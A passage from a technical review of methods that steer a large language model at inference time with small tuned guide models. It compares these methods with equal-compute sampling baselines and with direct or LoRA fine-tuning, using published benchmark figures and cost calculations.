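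The one-way shift is more of a worry, particularly when a task has only a few possible answers. StrategyQA and Coin Flip have yes-or-no answers, so a guide that favours one answer could gain or lose points without understanding the questions any better. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice news questions, the contrast term could have included a general preference for certain letters. The control is to average each letter's contrast over a separate set of questions, then add those four constants in place of the contrast for each question. If accuracy still rises by about 2.3 points, the guide's knowledge of the news contributed little to the gain.

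Open-ended answers can shift in one direction too. Liu and colleagues varied the weight on the contrast term from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. The share of true answers rose with the weight throughout, but the share of informative answers peaked at a weight of 0.4. They suggest that too much tuning makes the model more likely to decline to answer. The words that proxy-tuning promoted most include "There", typically in "There is no scientific", and "provide", typically in "I cannot provide".

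On a test full of false premises, a general push towards doubt will raise the score even if the guide can't distinguish false premises from true ones. A text version of the sham would be a short prompt instructing the large base model to question the premise and avoid guessing. Adding questions with true premises would show whether the combined system's answers express doubt about those too.

Yin and colleagues recommend counting how many correct answers a method breaks as well as how many wrong ones it fixes. This count would also be useful for every variant of the proxy-tuning formula. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can compute all the variants from one set of saved logits. For longer answers, they have to run each variant separately, because a different early token changes everything that follows.

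## Giving one model the same computation

A combined system uses more computation per answer than any of its models would alone, and extra computation can improve answers even without a guide. For example, a model that solves a maths problem 12 times and reports its most common answer will usually beat the same model solving it once. So when a combined system beats a single run of one model, the gain may come from the guide or from the extra computation. To tell which, researchers have to compare the system with one model given the same amount of computation and an effective way to use it.

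### Three ways to spend it

Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ complete responses. The result depends heavily on the scorer, which can be a trained reward model or, as in weak-to-strong search, the guide and the small untuned model together.

Majority voting needs no scorer. The model answers $N$ times with random sampling, and the method returns the most frequent final answer. Suppose a model is right in 40% of its attempts. If its wrong answers are scattered, the vote will usually pick the right one, but if 45% of its attempts make the same mistake, the vote will tend to pick that mistake. The method only works for answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or letters.

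Beam search extends several partial texts at each step and keeps the results with the highest total probability under the model. Chunk-level search, described earlier, instead samples the extensions and ranks them with the small pair.

### What counts as the same budget

| Unit | What to count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Responses generated | Ignores model size and the cost of scoring |
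| Forward passes | Runs of each network | Treats a 7B run like a 70B run |
| Arithmetic operations | About 2 × parameters × tokens | Ignores time spent moving data |
| Elapsed time | Seconds on the same hardware | Depends on software, caching and number of processors |

The factor of 2 comes from counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) does. Attention adds computation that grows with the length of the text. By that paper's formulas, attention in Qwen3-1.7B requires as much computation as the rest of the network only at about 15,000 tokens of context, so the parameter count gives a good estimate of the computation for short answers.

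Here is the count for proxy-tuning with a 70B base model and two 7B helpers, assuming answers of equal length:

| System | Parameters used per token | Operations per token | Answers for the price of one combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 84B | 168 billion | 1 |
| Large base model alone | 70B | 140 billion | 1.2 |
| Guide alone | 7B | 14 billion | 12 |

An equal computation budget barely helps the large base model, which can generate only six answers for every five from the combination, but it helps the guide a great deal. In the proxy-tuning experiments, the 7B guide solved 23.0% of the GSM word problems with one greedy answer each, and the combination with a 70B base model solved 32.0%. A vote over 12 answers from the guide would use about as much computation as the combination and might close much of that gap, but the experiments didn't include one. With a 13B base model,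 the combination totals 27B parameters, and the same computation allows two answers from the base model or nearly four from the guide.

The mismatch is larger for ThinkLogit, which uses 35 billion parameters, equivalent in computation to 23 attempts by its 1.5B guide. On the 2025 AIME, the combination got one more answer right out of 240 than the guide did with single attempts, so a vote among 23 attempts by the guide would probably beat the combination.

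Mitchell and colleagues measured 6.1 tokens per second for emulated fine-tuning with a 70B base model and two 7B models, against 9.3 for the tuned 70B model and 28 for the tuned 7B model. The combination therefore takes about 50% longer per token than the tuned 70B model, although it does only about 20% more arithmetic. A 7B model does a tenth of the 70B model's arithmetic but takes a third of its time per token. Running the three models one after another would give 5.6 tokens per second, close to the measured speed.

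Extra samples also appear to use less computation when it is measured in time, because a processor can load a model's weights once and use them for many samples in parallel. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, timed a 14B model writing one step of a solution. One candidate took 0.59 seconds and 16 candidates took 1.82 seconds, about three times as long for 16 times the text.

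The computation used for scoring should be counted too, though it can be small. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), scoring 32 solutions with a small trained verifier took 2.0% as much computation as writing them. Two 7B models scoring a 70B model's text would add about 20% to the arithmetic but less to the running time, since they can process many tokens at once.

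Even a baseline with exactly the same compute can be too weak, because a single model may do better with less compute used differently. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) addresses this in its study of looped models, which pass text through some of their own layers repeatedly. It compares them with the "best cheaper" run, which is the most accurate run of the plain model, at any setting, that uses no more compute. At 0.8 billion parameters, the looped model beat this baseline at first. But when the plain model was given budget forcing, a rule that controls when it stops reasoning and answers, it beat the ordinary looped model without using more compute.

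### Weak-to-strong search with GPT-2 guides

Weak-to-strong search is a good test case because Zhou and colleagues compared it with best-of-N using the same number of samples. Their algorithm keeps $W$ partial responses and samples $K$ continuations of each, so they set $N = WK$.

Their first two tasks were continuing film reviews positively and summarising Reddit posts. As the "gold" standard, they used a sentiment classifier for the reviews and a reward model built on Llama-2-7B for the summaries. They used these scorers to label the better response in each pair, then trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on the pairs. In these tasks, the "small untuned model" had already learned the task format from the same responses, so the difference between the two small models mostly reflects the preference training.

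This pair guided GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 1,000 test prompts per task. The guided models used $W = 4$, $K = 4$ and chunks of five tokens, and were compared with best-of-16. The other comparisons were the large model with a task prompt, emulated fine-tuning for the two GPT-2 models, and direct fine-tuning of each large model on the same preference data.

On summarisation, search clearly beat every other method that didn't change the large model's weights, and it nearly matched direct fine-tuning. Most of the large models could already summarise better than the guide, so the guide's ability can't explain the result. On sentiment, emulated fine-tuning did better where it was available. That comparison somewhat favours emulated fine-tuning, since Zhou and colleagues reported its best result from five weightings but used one fixed setting for search.

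They suggest that changing sentiment takes only small changes of wording, such as replacing "hate" with "love", while improving a summary takes changes over longer stretches. Their tests fit this. With 16 candidates per round, sentiment scores were highest when the system kept one partial text and tried 16 continuations, while summaries were best when it kept eight and tried two continuations of each. So two systems can draw the same number of samples and still get quite different results.

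### AlpacaEval 2.0

The harder test used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares each response with one of its own. The score is a win rate adjusted for response length. All the steered models were already instruction-tuned, so this experiment measures how much an existing assistant improves, not how well a base model can be turned into one.

Zhou and colleagues used two ready-made 7B guides, Zephyr and Tulu, each with the version from before its preference training. Alone, Zephyr won 13.2% of comparisons and Tulu 9.5%. The number of samples was 16 for the two smaller steered models and 4 for the others:

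| Steered model | Alone | Beam search, no guide | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10.1 | 10.2 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 16.2 | 16.0 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 21.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
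| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | not reported | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

In the paper's headline result, guidance from Zephyr raises Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9%. Best-of-4, which uses the same scores to choose among four finished answers, reaches 36.6%, or 2.2 of the 3.5 points gained. Across all ten pairings of guide and steered model, search gains 3.6 points on average and best-of-N gains about half that.

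Search beats best-of-N in all ten pairings, which is good evidence that choosing during generation helps. The evidence is thin for GPT-3.5, where search leads by 0.5 and 1.2 points, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as "significantly outperforming" best-of-N. Without the length adjustment to win rates, the leads shrink to 0.1 points, less than one response in 805. The researchers had to use long chunks of 100 tokens for this model because its interface reprocesses the whole text at every call, and longer chunks make search more like best-of-N.

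### What these controls exclude

| Simpler explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The guide writes better answers itself | Guide alone | Excluded, except that Zephyr nearly matches its combination with Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| The steered model only needed a wider search | Beam search without a guide | Excluded on the length-adjusted score |
| Choosing among finished samples is enough | Best-of-N with the small pair's scores | Explains about half the gain |
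| Any good scorer would do | Best-of-N with another scorer | Not tested in this paper |

Without the length adjustment, beam search alone raises Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate from 32.2% to 35.1%, nearly half of the increase from search with Zephyr. Two reward models rated the responses from ordinary sampling higher, so beam search's higher win rate probably doesn't mean better answers.

The best-of-N control also uses the guide's scores, so beating it shows the value of choosing more often but not the value of the guide itself. A control without the guide would have a different scorer choose among the same samples, or ask the steered model to compare its own answers.

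The AlpacaEval experiments also lack the directly tuned reference model that the GPT-2 experiments had. Zhou and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce the training that produced Zephyr and Tulu, so they couldn't apply it to the large models. Without that model's score, we can't tell whether 37.9% is most of the available improvement or a small part of it.

Several of the same researchers later tested another scorer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, trained models to rate partial responses directly, and compared them with the log-ratio of the small pair. They steered four instruction-tuned models with two sets of guides. With four samples or candidates in each case, the average win rates over the eight pairings are:

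| Scorer | Best-of-4 | Chunk-level search |
|---|---|---|
| Small pair's log-ratio | not reported | 20.5 |
| Separately trained scorer | 20.7 | 23.1 |

Plain best-of-4 with the trained scorer does about as well as weak-to-strong search. It is slightly ahead in seven of the eight pairings, but search is ahead in five on the unadjusted win rate. When chunk-level search uses the trained scorer too, it beats best-of-4 in all eight. Searching in chunks is therefore competitive at equal sampling, but the small pair of tuned and untuned models doesn't seem to be an especially good scorer. The pair is more convenient, because anyone can download both models, while a scorer for partial responses usually needs its own training.

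### A later method on the clock

Geuter and colleagues report both accuracy and time, which allows a stricter comparison. Their method, guided speculative inference, reverses the usual roles. A small model drafts $n$ candidates for the next step of a solution, and a reward model scores them. The system then adjusts each score by how much more likely the large model finds the step:

$$\tilde r = r + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{large}}}{\pi_{\text{small}}}$$

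The system picks a candidate at random, strongly favouring high scores. If the chosen candidate scores below 0.5, the system discards it and has the large model write $n$ candidates instead. The purpose is to get the large model's quality in less time, not to add tuning that the large model lacks.

The baselines apply the same stepwise best-of-n to each model alone. These are averages over five benchmarks, four of them in maths, for Qwen3 models with 1.7B and 14B parameters. The times per problem are the published seconds per step multiplied by the number of steps:

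| Candidates per step | 1.7B alone | 14B alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5 (4.7 s) | 67.5 (13.7 s) | 61.5 (8.4 s) |
| 4 | 56.6 (9.4 s) | 68.9 (20.7 s) | 65.2 (15.0 s) |
| 16 | 58.5 (26.4 s) | 69.4 (45.1 s) | 66.9 (33.3 s) |
| 64 | 59.7 (79.5 s) | 69.6 (119.7 s) | 67.0 (93.9 s) |

The abstract's "up to 28%" lower latency comes from the second row, where the combined system takes 15.0 seconds and the 14B model takes 20.7. But the 14B model is 3.7 points more accurate in that row. With a single candidate, the 14B model scores 67.5 in 13.7 seconds, which is more accurate and faster than the combination with four. Even with 256 candidates, the combination reaches only 67.2.

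The combination is useful when less time is available. It scores 61.5 in 8.4 seconds, while the small model with four candidates scores 56.6 in 9.4 seconds, and the 14B model can't finish within 9.4 seconds. But this comparison favors the combination, because it keeps three models on three processors, while the 14B model needs only one processor to write one candidate.

On a second pair, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5B and 7B parameters, the combination scores 59.5 in 4.6 seconds with four candidates. The 7B model alone scores 58.2 in 3.6 seconds with one candidate and 61.3 in 5.8 seconds with four. The combination falls almost exactly on a straight line between those two results, so two or three candidates from the 7B model alone would probably do about as well in the same time.

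### Nudging's speed and the missing cache

In the uncached GSM8K test mentioned earlier, Fei and colleagues measured 286 seconds for nudging, 3,026 for averaging and 5,330 for proxy-tuning, which makes nudging nearly 19 times as fast as proxy-tuning. But without a cache, every call had to process the question and the partial answer from the beginning.

Suppose the question has 100 tokens and the answer has 200. Without a cache, a method that calls each model once per token processes 100 tokens, then 101, and so on up to 299, or 39,900 in total per model. With a cache, each model would process about 300. Nudging generates up to 16 tokens per call and makes roughly a tenth as many calls, so it processes about 4,000 tokens of repeated text per model. Most of its lead comes from avoiding work that a cache would have removed for every method.

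With caching, nudging has a 15% overhead, so it runs at 0.87 times the speed of Llama-2-70B alone. The three-model sum runs at about 0.66 times the speed of a 70B model, based on the speeds from Mitchell and colleagues. The hardware and software differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that nudging is about 1.3 times as fast as proxy-tuning, not 19 times.

Most people who can run proxy-tuning will be hosting the models themselves and can turn caching on. The uncached times matter to people who rent models through a text interface, but proxy-tuning rarely works there.

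Speculative decoding can make emulated fine-tuning faster still without changing its output. The guide writes a block of tokens, and the large base model and the small untuned model each check the whole block in one pass. The system keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement with the full formula and continues from there. Mitchell and colleagues found that blocks of eight worked best, raising the speed on the ELI5 questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second.

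At that speed, the combination is faster than the tuned 70B model, which generated 9.3 tokens per second. But the 70B model was decoding normally, and it could also use a 7B model to draft its text. A fair comparison would use drafting for both systems.

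## Fine-tuning the large model directly

The tuned 70B model in that comparison runs without helper models, but it must be trained first. It marks the top of the gap-closed scale, and for anyone who can afford the training, it is also an alternative to combining models at inference time.

### Two different references

"Directly tuned" can mean either of two models. Most papers use the chat model that the developer released, such as Llama-2-70B-Chat. A few take the large base model and fine-tune it on exactly the data that trained the guide. If $C$ is the combined system's score and $T$ a reference's score, then

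$$T_{\text{released}} - C = (T_{\text{same-data}} - C) + (T_{\text{released}} - T_{\text{same-data}})$$

The first bracket is the loss from steering the large model instead of training it. The second comes from every other difference between the two training runs, such as more data, extra stages or better settings. If a paper reports only the released model's score, readers can't separate the two. The second bracket can be negative, because a developer's general-purpose training may suit a particular task badly. A combination can then beat the released model even if steering the large model works much less well than training it would.

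Liu and colleagues report GSM scores for both references, using the same answer extraction. When a 7B guide trained on GSM's own problems steers Llama-2-70B, the combination scores 53.9. Llama-2-70B-Chat scores 51.8, and the 70B model fine-tuned on the same problems as the guide scores 67.9. The combination is therefore 2.1 points above the chat model but 14.0 below the fine-tuned one. The paper rightly uses the fine-tuned model as its reference here, since a comparison with only the chat model could have been presented as a win over direct tuning.

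A released model is a closer match when the guide comes from the same release. Meta put the 7B and 70B Chat models through the same general stages, so proxy-tuning's main experiment compares models with roughly similar training. The match is much worse in the cross-family test described earlier, in which Fei and colleagues steered Gemma-2-27B with the 7B Llama-2 chat model. The combination beat Llama-2-70B-Chat, which has a different base model, but Gemma's own tuned 27B model scores 20.1 points higher than the combination on GSM8K and 8.1 points higher on MMLU.

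The released model is still a good practical baseline. If anyone can download it, users don't have to train it themselves, and a combination built on the same base model has to offer something the released model doesn't.

### Trivia and maths on the same data

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 at all three sizes on two tasks, using 87,622 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 7,473 word problems from GSM. Each model went through the data twice with the same settings. The tuned 7B model then served as the guide. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the paper's scores:

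| Task and size | Large base | Guide | Combined | Directly tuned | Gap closed from base | Gap closed from guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 13B | 36.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 84% | 3% |
| TriviaQA, 70B | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 95% |
| GSM, 13B | 6.6 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 84% | 32% |
| GSM, 70B | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | 49% |

Direct tuning beats steering in all four comparisons. At 70B, steering scores only 0.4 points lower on trivia but 14.0 points lower on maths. The paper's average for the two tasks doesn't show this difference, because it reports only that steering closes 86.9% of the gap between the raw base model and the directly tuned one.

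The most likely explanation is that the tuning mainly has to teach the answer format. The answer to a trivia question is usually a name that the 70B model has already seen in pretraining. But the test requires an exact match, so an untuned model gets no credit for giving the right name within a sentence. A 7B model can learn to give only the name about as well as a 70B model can, and the contrast term transfers that format to the larger model.

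The 70B model learns more than the 7B model from the same maths problems. After identical training it scores 27.3 points higher, but the contrast term contains only what the 7B model learned. Liu and colleagues also examined individual equations in GSM answers, this time with the chat guide and the 13B base model. On average, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 to the left of the equals sign and by 0.056 to the right. The small models therefore have the most influence over which calculation to do next, where their judgement is probably poor.

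Small losses also build up over a long solution, whereas a trivia answer has only one step. Suppose a math problem takes five steps, all of which have to be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 92.6% of the time solves 68% of problems, and one that gets each step right 88.4% of the time solves 54%. A difference of about four points per step is therefore enough to produce the whole gap on GSM.

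This explanation is incomplete. At 13B, the directly tuned model beats the guide by 3.7 points on trivia, but the combination beats it by only 0.1. The larger model's extra knowledge should have helped the combination there too. Two tasks in one model family aren't enough evidence to explain why it didn't.

### A wider same-data test

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, ran a similar comparison on four pairs of models and 11 tasks, including news topics, sentiment, grammar and commonsense questions. These are the average accuracies:

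| Small and large model | Large, untuned | Small, fully tuned | Proxy-tuning | New method | Large, LoRA | Large, fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B and 13B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 85.8 | 88.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 and v0.2 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 92.1 | 89.7 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B and 32B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 88.3 | 94.1 |

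Full fine-tuning of the large model has the best average for every pair. Proxy-tuning trails it by 3.7 to 8.5 points and also trails the fully tuned small model every time. With Qwen3, it does slightly worse than the unmodified large model. The models in each pair are close in size, and the two Mistral models are equally large, so the large model had less to add than a 70B model would, but these are still poor results for proxy-tuning.

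The new method keeps the same formula but trains the guide differently. Ordinary proxy-tuning trains the guide to answer well alone. An earlier variant, consistent proxy tuning, trains it so that the whole sum gives the right answer, which requires querying the large model for every training example. Xie and colleagues query it for only about 1.5% of the examples on average. For most of the others, they estimate the large model's logits with a Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to the queries already made.

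This improves on ordinary proxy-tuning by 1.9 to 8.1 points and comes within 0.5 points of full fine-tuning on Qwen3. Some of the loss from steering therefore comes from training the guide without accounting for the model it will steer.

Xie and colleagues also point out that their method beats LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning, on Llama-2. It beats LoRA on Qwen3 and DeepSeek as well, but the LoRA scores look too low. LoRA lowered the 32B DeepSeek model's accuracy on CoPA, a test of cause and effect, from 93.6 to 89.4. On CoLA, a grammar test, it lowered accuracy from 72.2 to 70.1, while full fine-tuning raised it to 88.1. When training makes a model worse at the task it is trained on, a badly chosen setting is the likely cause.

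### Claims to beat direct tuning

Proxy-tuning's best-known win over a directly tuned model is on open-ended TruthfulQA. Liu and colleagues also report the test's two requirements, truth and informativeness, separately:

| Llama-2 system | Informative | True | Both | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B combined | 91.4 | 90.5 | 82.0 | 57.4 |
| 13B Chat | 93.0 | 87.3 | 80.4 | 61.6 |
| 70B combined | 92.8 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 59.2 |
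| 70B Chat | 93.8 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 68.3 |

The 70B combination is 6.5 points more truthful and 1.0 point less informative. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that direct tuning damages knowledge. This is reasonable, because training on new data can make a network forget what it learned before.

The other scores don't fit that explanation well. Among the Chat models, the score falls slightly with size, from 81.3 at 7B to 80.4 and 79.6, and the 7B model can hardly be ahead because it knows more. In the multiple-choice version, where hedging doesn't help, 70B-Chat beats the combination by 9.1 points. A model that had lost the relevant facts should have trouble there too, although tuning may also have made 70B-Chat better at choosing a letter.

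In the tests by Mitchell and colleagues described earlier, the combination was less factual on average than the large tuned model. If direct tuning destroyed much knowledge, we would also expect the combination to be more factual.

Nudging's claim rests on its average over 11 benchmarks, which is 57.9 with Llama-2, compared with 56.7 for 70B-Chat. The Chat model does better on six of the 11 and ties on one. Nudging's lead comes from Coin Flip, where it scores 57.4 and the Chat model 38.3. Fei and colleagues explain that large tuned models tend to answer that the coin has a 50% chance of being tails up, even though the question lists every flip and has a definite answer. Guessing heads or tails would score about 50, so nudging's score is little evidence that it can keep track of the coin either.

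OLMo's average depends on one benchmark in the same way. Removing the benchmark on which nudging has its largest lead gives these averages, calculated from the individual scores:

| Family | All 11: nudging | All 11: tuned | Benchmark removed | Other 10: nudging | Other 10: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 57.9 | 56.7 | Coin Flip | 57.9 | 58.6 |
| OLMo | 40.8 | 39.2 | MultiArith | 37.8 | 39.8 |
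| Gemma-2 | 70.3 | 74.4 | Coin Flip | 73.1 | 80.8 |

Dropping a method's best benchmark always makes it look worse, so the right-hand columns aren't fairer averages, but they do show that neither lead is broad. Nudging comes close to the tuned Llama-2 and OLMo models, which is impressive for a method that does no training.

OLMo also shows the clearest sign of damage from tuning. Its tuned 7B model solves 14.1% of GSM8K, while the base model solves 18.8%. But the drop could also mean that the tuned model is a weak reference, since better training on the same data might have avoided it.

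In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that repeated passes over a narrow dataset eroded a model's general ability to follow instructions without improving quality on the target task. Validation loss got worse after about two passes. A developer can limit the erosion by stopping earlier.

A weak reference explains the two headline wins better than erosion does. To test for erosion directly, one could ask the large model factual questions outside the guide's data, before and after tuning it on that data.

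Direct training can do worse than a method that starts with a small model, though. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ran reinforcement learning on a small model, then trained the resulting change in behaviour into a 7B model. For the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, the 7B model did better this way than when reinforcement learning was applied to it directly. The transfer took about four hours on eight A100 processors. The tuned model runs without a guide, so this method is another baseline for anyone who has a trained guide and access to the large model's weights.

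### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning of a 70B model needs a lot of hardware. Liu and colleagues used four A100s for their 7B and 13B models but a 256-chip TPU system for the 70B one. Training uses most of the memory because it stores several extra numbers for every weight it changes.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. A weight matrix $W$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns becomes

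$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank $r$ is small, often between 8 and 64. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together have $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ parameters.

One of Llama-2-70B's square attention matrices measures 8,192 by 8,192, so it has 67.1 million parameters. At rank 16, its LoRA addition has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 parameters, or 0.4% as many. The whole model has 80 layers with seven such matrices each:

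| Matrices in one layer | Size of each | LoRA parameters at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output (2) | 8,192 × 8,192 | 524,288 |
| Key and value (2) | 8,192 × 1,024 | 294,912 |
| Feed-forward (3) | 8,192 × 28,672 | 1,769,472 |
| Total | | 2,588,672 |

Multiplying by 80 gives 207 million trainable parameters, about 0.3% of the model. At 16 bits each, they take about 0.4 gigabytes. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W$ once, and the model then runs as fast as before.

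The frozen weights still have to be in memory, but a quantised variant of LoRA stores them at lower precision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as able to tune a 70B model on a single 48-gigabyte processor. Running a 70B model with two 7B helpers takes 168 gigabytes at 16 bits, or 42 at 4 bits. Anyone with the hardware to run the combination comfortably can probably tune the large model too.

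### How close LoRA comes to full fine-tuning

Older results were mixed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises several of them, including an average loss of 1.96 points over more than 100 tasks on one small model. On Llama-2-7B, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning at ranks 16 and 64. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) argues that much of LoRA's shortfall against full fine-tuning came from how people used it. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for each. LoRA reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size. It also did as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on maths, even at rank 1.

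LoRA had to cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, whereas many earlier papers had applied it only to attention. It also needed enough parameters for the amount of data, and it learned more slowly once the data exceeded its capacity. In some tests it also did worse with large batches, and a higher rank didn't help.

Such a low rank is enough for reinforcement learning because the training signal carries little information. If each attempt at a problem yields about one bit, right or wrong, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield roughly 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 addition to an 8B model has about 3 million parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) uses far smaller updates, often under a kilobyte, and comes close to the performance of full fine-tuning, but only for reinforcement learning on large models.

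O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in 72 matched settings, using nine models and four customers' datasets. Full fine-tuning was at least as good in every setting, but LoRA kept a median of 98% of the improvement. The average difference in loss shrank from 0.008 nats at 0.6B parameters to 0.003 at 32B. At a difference of 0.003 nats, the LoRA model gives the correct next token about 0.3% less probability. On a 235B model, the difference was between 0.002 and 0.016 nats. For the large models that people want to steer, LoRA is a good substitute for full fine-tuning when the dataset is modest.

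Models tuned with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can differ even when their losses are similar. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, so the models might behave differently on material outside the test.

LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so a researcher who reuses the rate from a full fine-tuning recipe will get a poor LoRA baseline. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the full fine-tuning rate, and O'Neill and colleagues found a typical ratio of about 33.

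Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 studies that proposed or tested improved versions of LoRA, and 46 of them reported results at one fixed learning rate. When Lee and colleagues tuned the rate for each method, nine improved versions and plain LoRA all peaked within 1 to 2% of each other. A paper on model combination can make the same mistake by fine-tuning its reference model at one fixed learning rate, and steering will then appear to beat fine-tuning.

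### When training pays for itself

Training costs money once, while a combined system costs extra for every token. If $F$ is the cost of training and $c$ the cost of processing one token, the two options break even after

$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_{\text{combined}} - c_{\text{tuned}}}$$

tokens. For proxy-tuning, arithmetic operations are a convenient unit of cost. Let the large base model have $N_L$ parameters and each of the two helpers $N_S$, and let the training run process $D$ tokens, counting repeats. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that full fine-tuning takes three times as many, and that LoRA takes slightly more than two thirds of that, or about 4. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the recipe with an open training library, also gives a figure of about 67%. The formula becomes

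$$n^* = \frac{4 N_L D}{2 \times 2 N_S} = \frac{N_L}{N_S}\,D$$

With a 70B model and 7B helpers, fine-tuning the large model takes less total compute than running the helpers once the system has processed more than ten times as many tokens as the training run did. Two passes over GSM's 7,473 problems amount to 14,946 worked problems, so the threshold is about 149,000 questions of similar length. With a 13B model it is about 28,000, because the helpers account for a larger share of the compute at inference.

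If the guide also needs LoRA training for the task, the factor drops from ten to nine. Trying five learning rates for the large model alone raises it to about fifty. That search could be avoided by using a LoRA learning rate of 0.001, which O'Neill and colleagues found was close to the best in nearly all their experiments, with models from 0.6B to 32B parameters and in both model families.

Training on general instruction data takes more compute. With a billion training tokens, the break-even point is 10 billion tokens, or 20 million exchanges of 500 tokens each. A popular service would reach that volume quickly, but a research group might never reach it.

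Nudging's overhead is easier to count in processor time, since it is about 15% of the large model's running time. If fine-tuning the large model takes 100 processor-hours, avoiding that overhead saves as much time as the training took after about 670 processor-hours of use. Proxy-tuning takes about 50% longer to run than a tuned 70B model, so compared with proxy-tuning, the same training run saves that much time after about 200 processor-hours.

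All of this assumes that the two options are equally good. On GSM at 70B, the tuned model is 14 points better, however few questions it answers. On TriviaQA the two are nearly equal, and the larger training set moves the break-even point to about 1.75 million questions. Someone who already has a trivia guide and has fewer questions than that would use less compute with the combination and lose only 0.4 points.

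### When direct tuning isn't an option

Some providers sell fine-tuning of their closed models, and a model tuned that way is the reference. Without such a service, nobody outside the company can measure how well the large model would perform after tuning. Liu and colleagues had no tuned version of GPT-3.5 to compare with, so we can't calculate what share of the gain from direct tuning their 2.3 points represent.

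When the large model is closed, a good substitute for fine-tuning it is to repeat the experiment on an open model and treat that model as closed. Xie and colleagues did this with all four of their pairs. They hid the large model's weights from the steering methods, then used those weights to fine-tune the model for comparison. This estimates how much performance is lost by steering instead of fine-tuning, though the estimate may not carry over to the closed model.

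Sometimes the weights are open but the guide's training data isn't, as with Llama-2-Chat. The released large model is then the only reference available for that guide, and a paper should label it as such. To measure the loss from steering, researchers can train a new guide and the large model on the same public dataset.

A company has a better reason to avoid tuning if it wants to reuse one customised guide with every strong new base model. It can do this with nudging, or with proxy-tuning combined with the byte-level method of Hayase and colleagues. Tuning would require a separate LoRA run for each base model, and a model that the company tests for only a week may never reach the break-even point. Tuning one or two of the base models on the guide's data would show roughly how much quality the company gives up by using the guide instead.

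The need to change a model's behaviour often is a weaker reason to combine models at inference time than it used to be. Thinking Machines Lab notes that one server can hold many LoRA adapters for the same base model and use them concurrently, so a customer's new requirements don't mean another copy of a 70B model. The baseline here should be a new LoRA training run for each change, including the time spent waiting for it.

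Steering keeps an advantage when the change has to be immediate or continuous. Mitchell and colleagues trained one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed their two contrast terms in varying proportions while a 70B model generated text. This let them move smoothly between the two goals without retraining. With direct tuning, a developer would have to train and compare separate models for several mixtures.

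## Safety and refusals against a safety-tuned model

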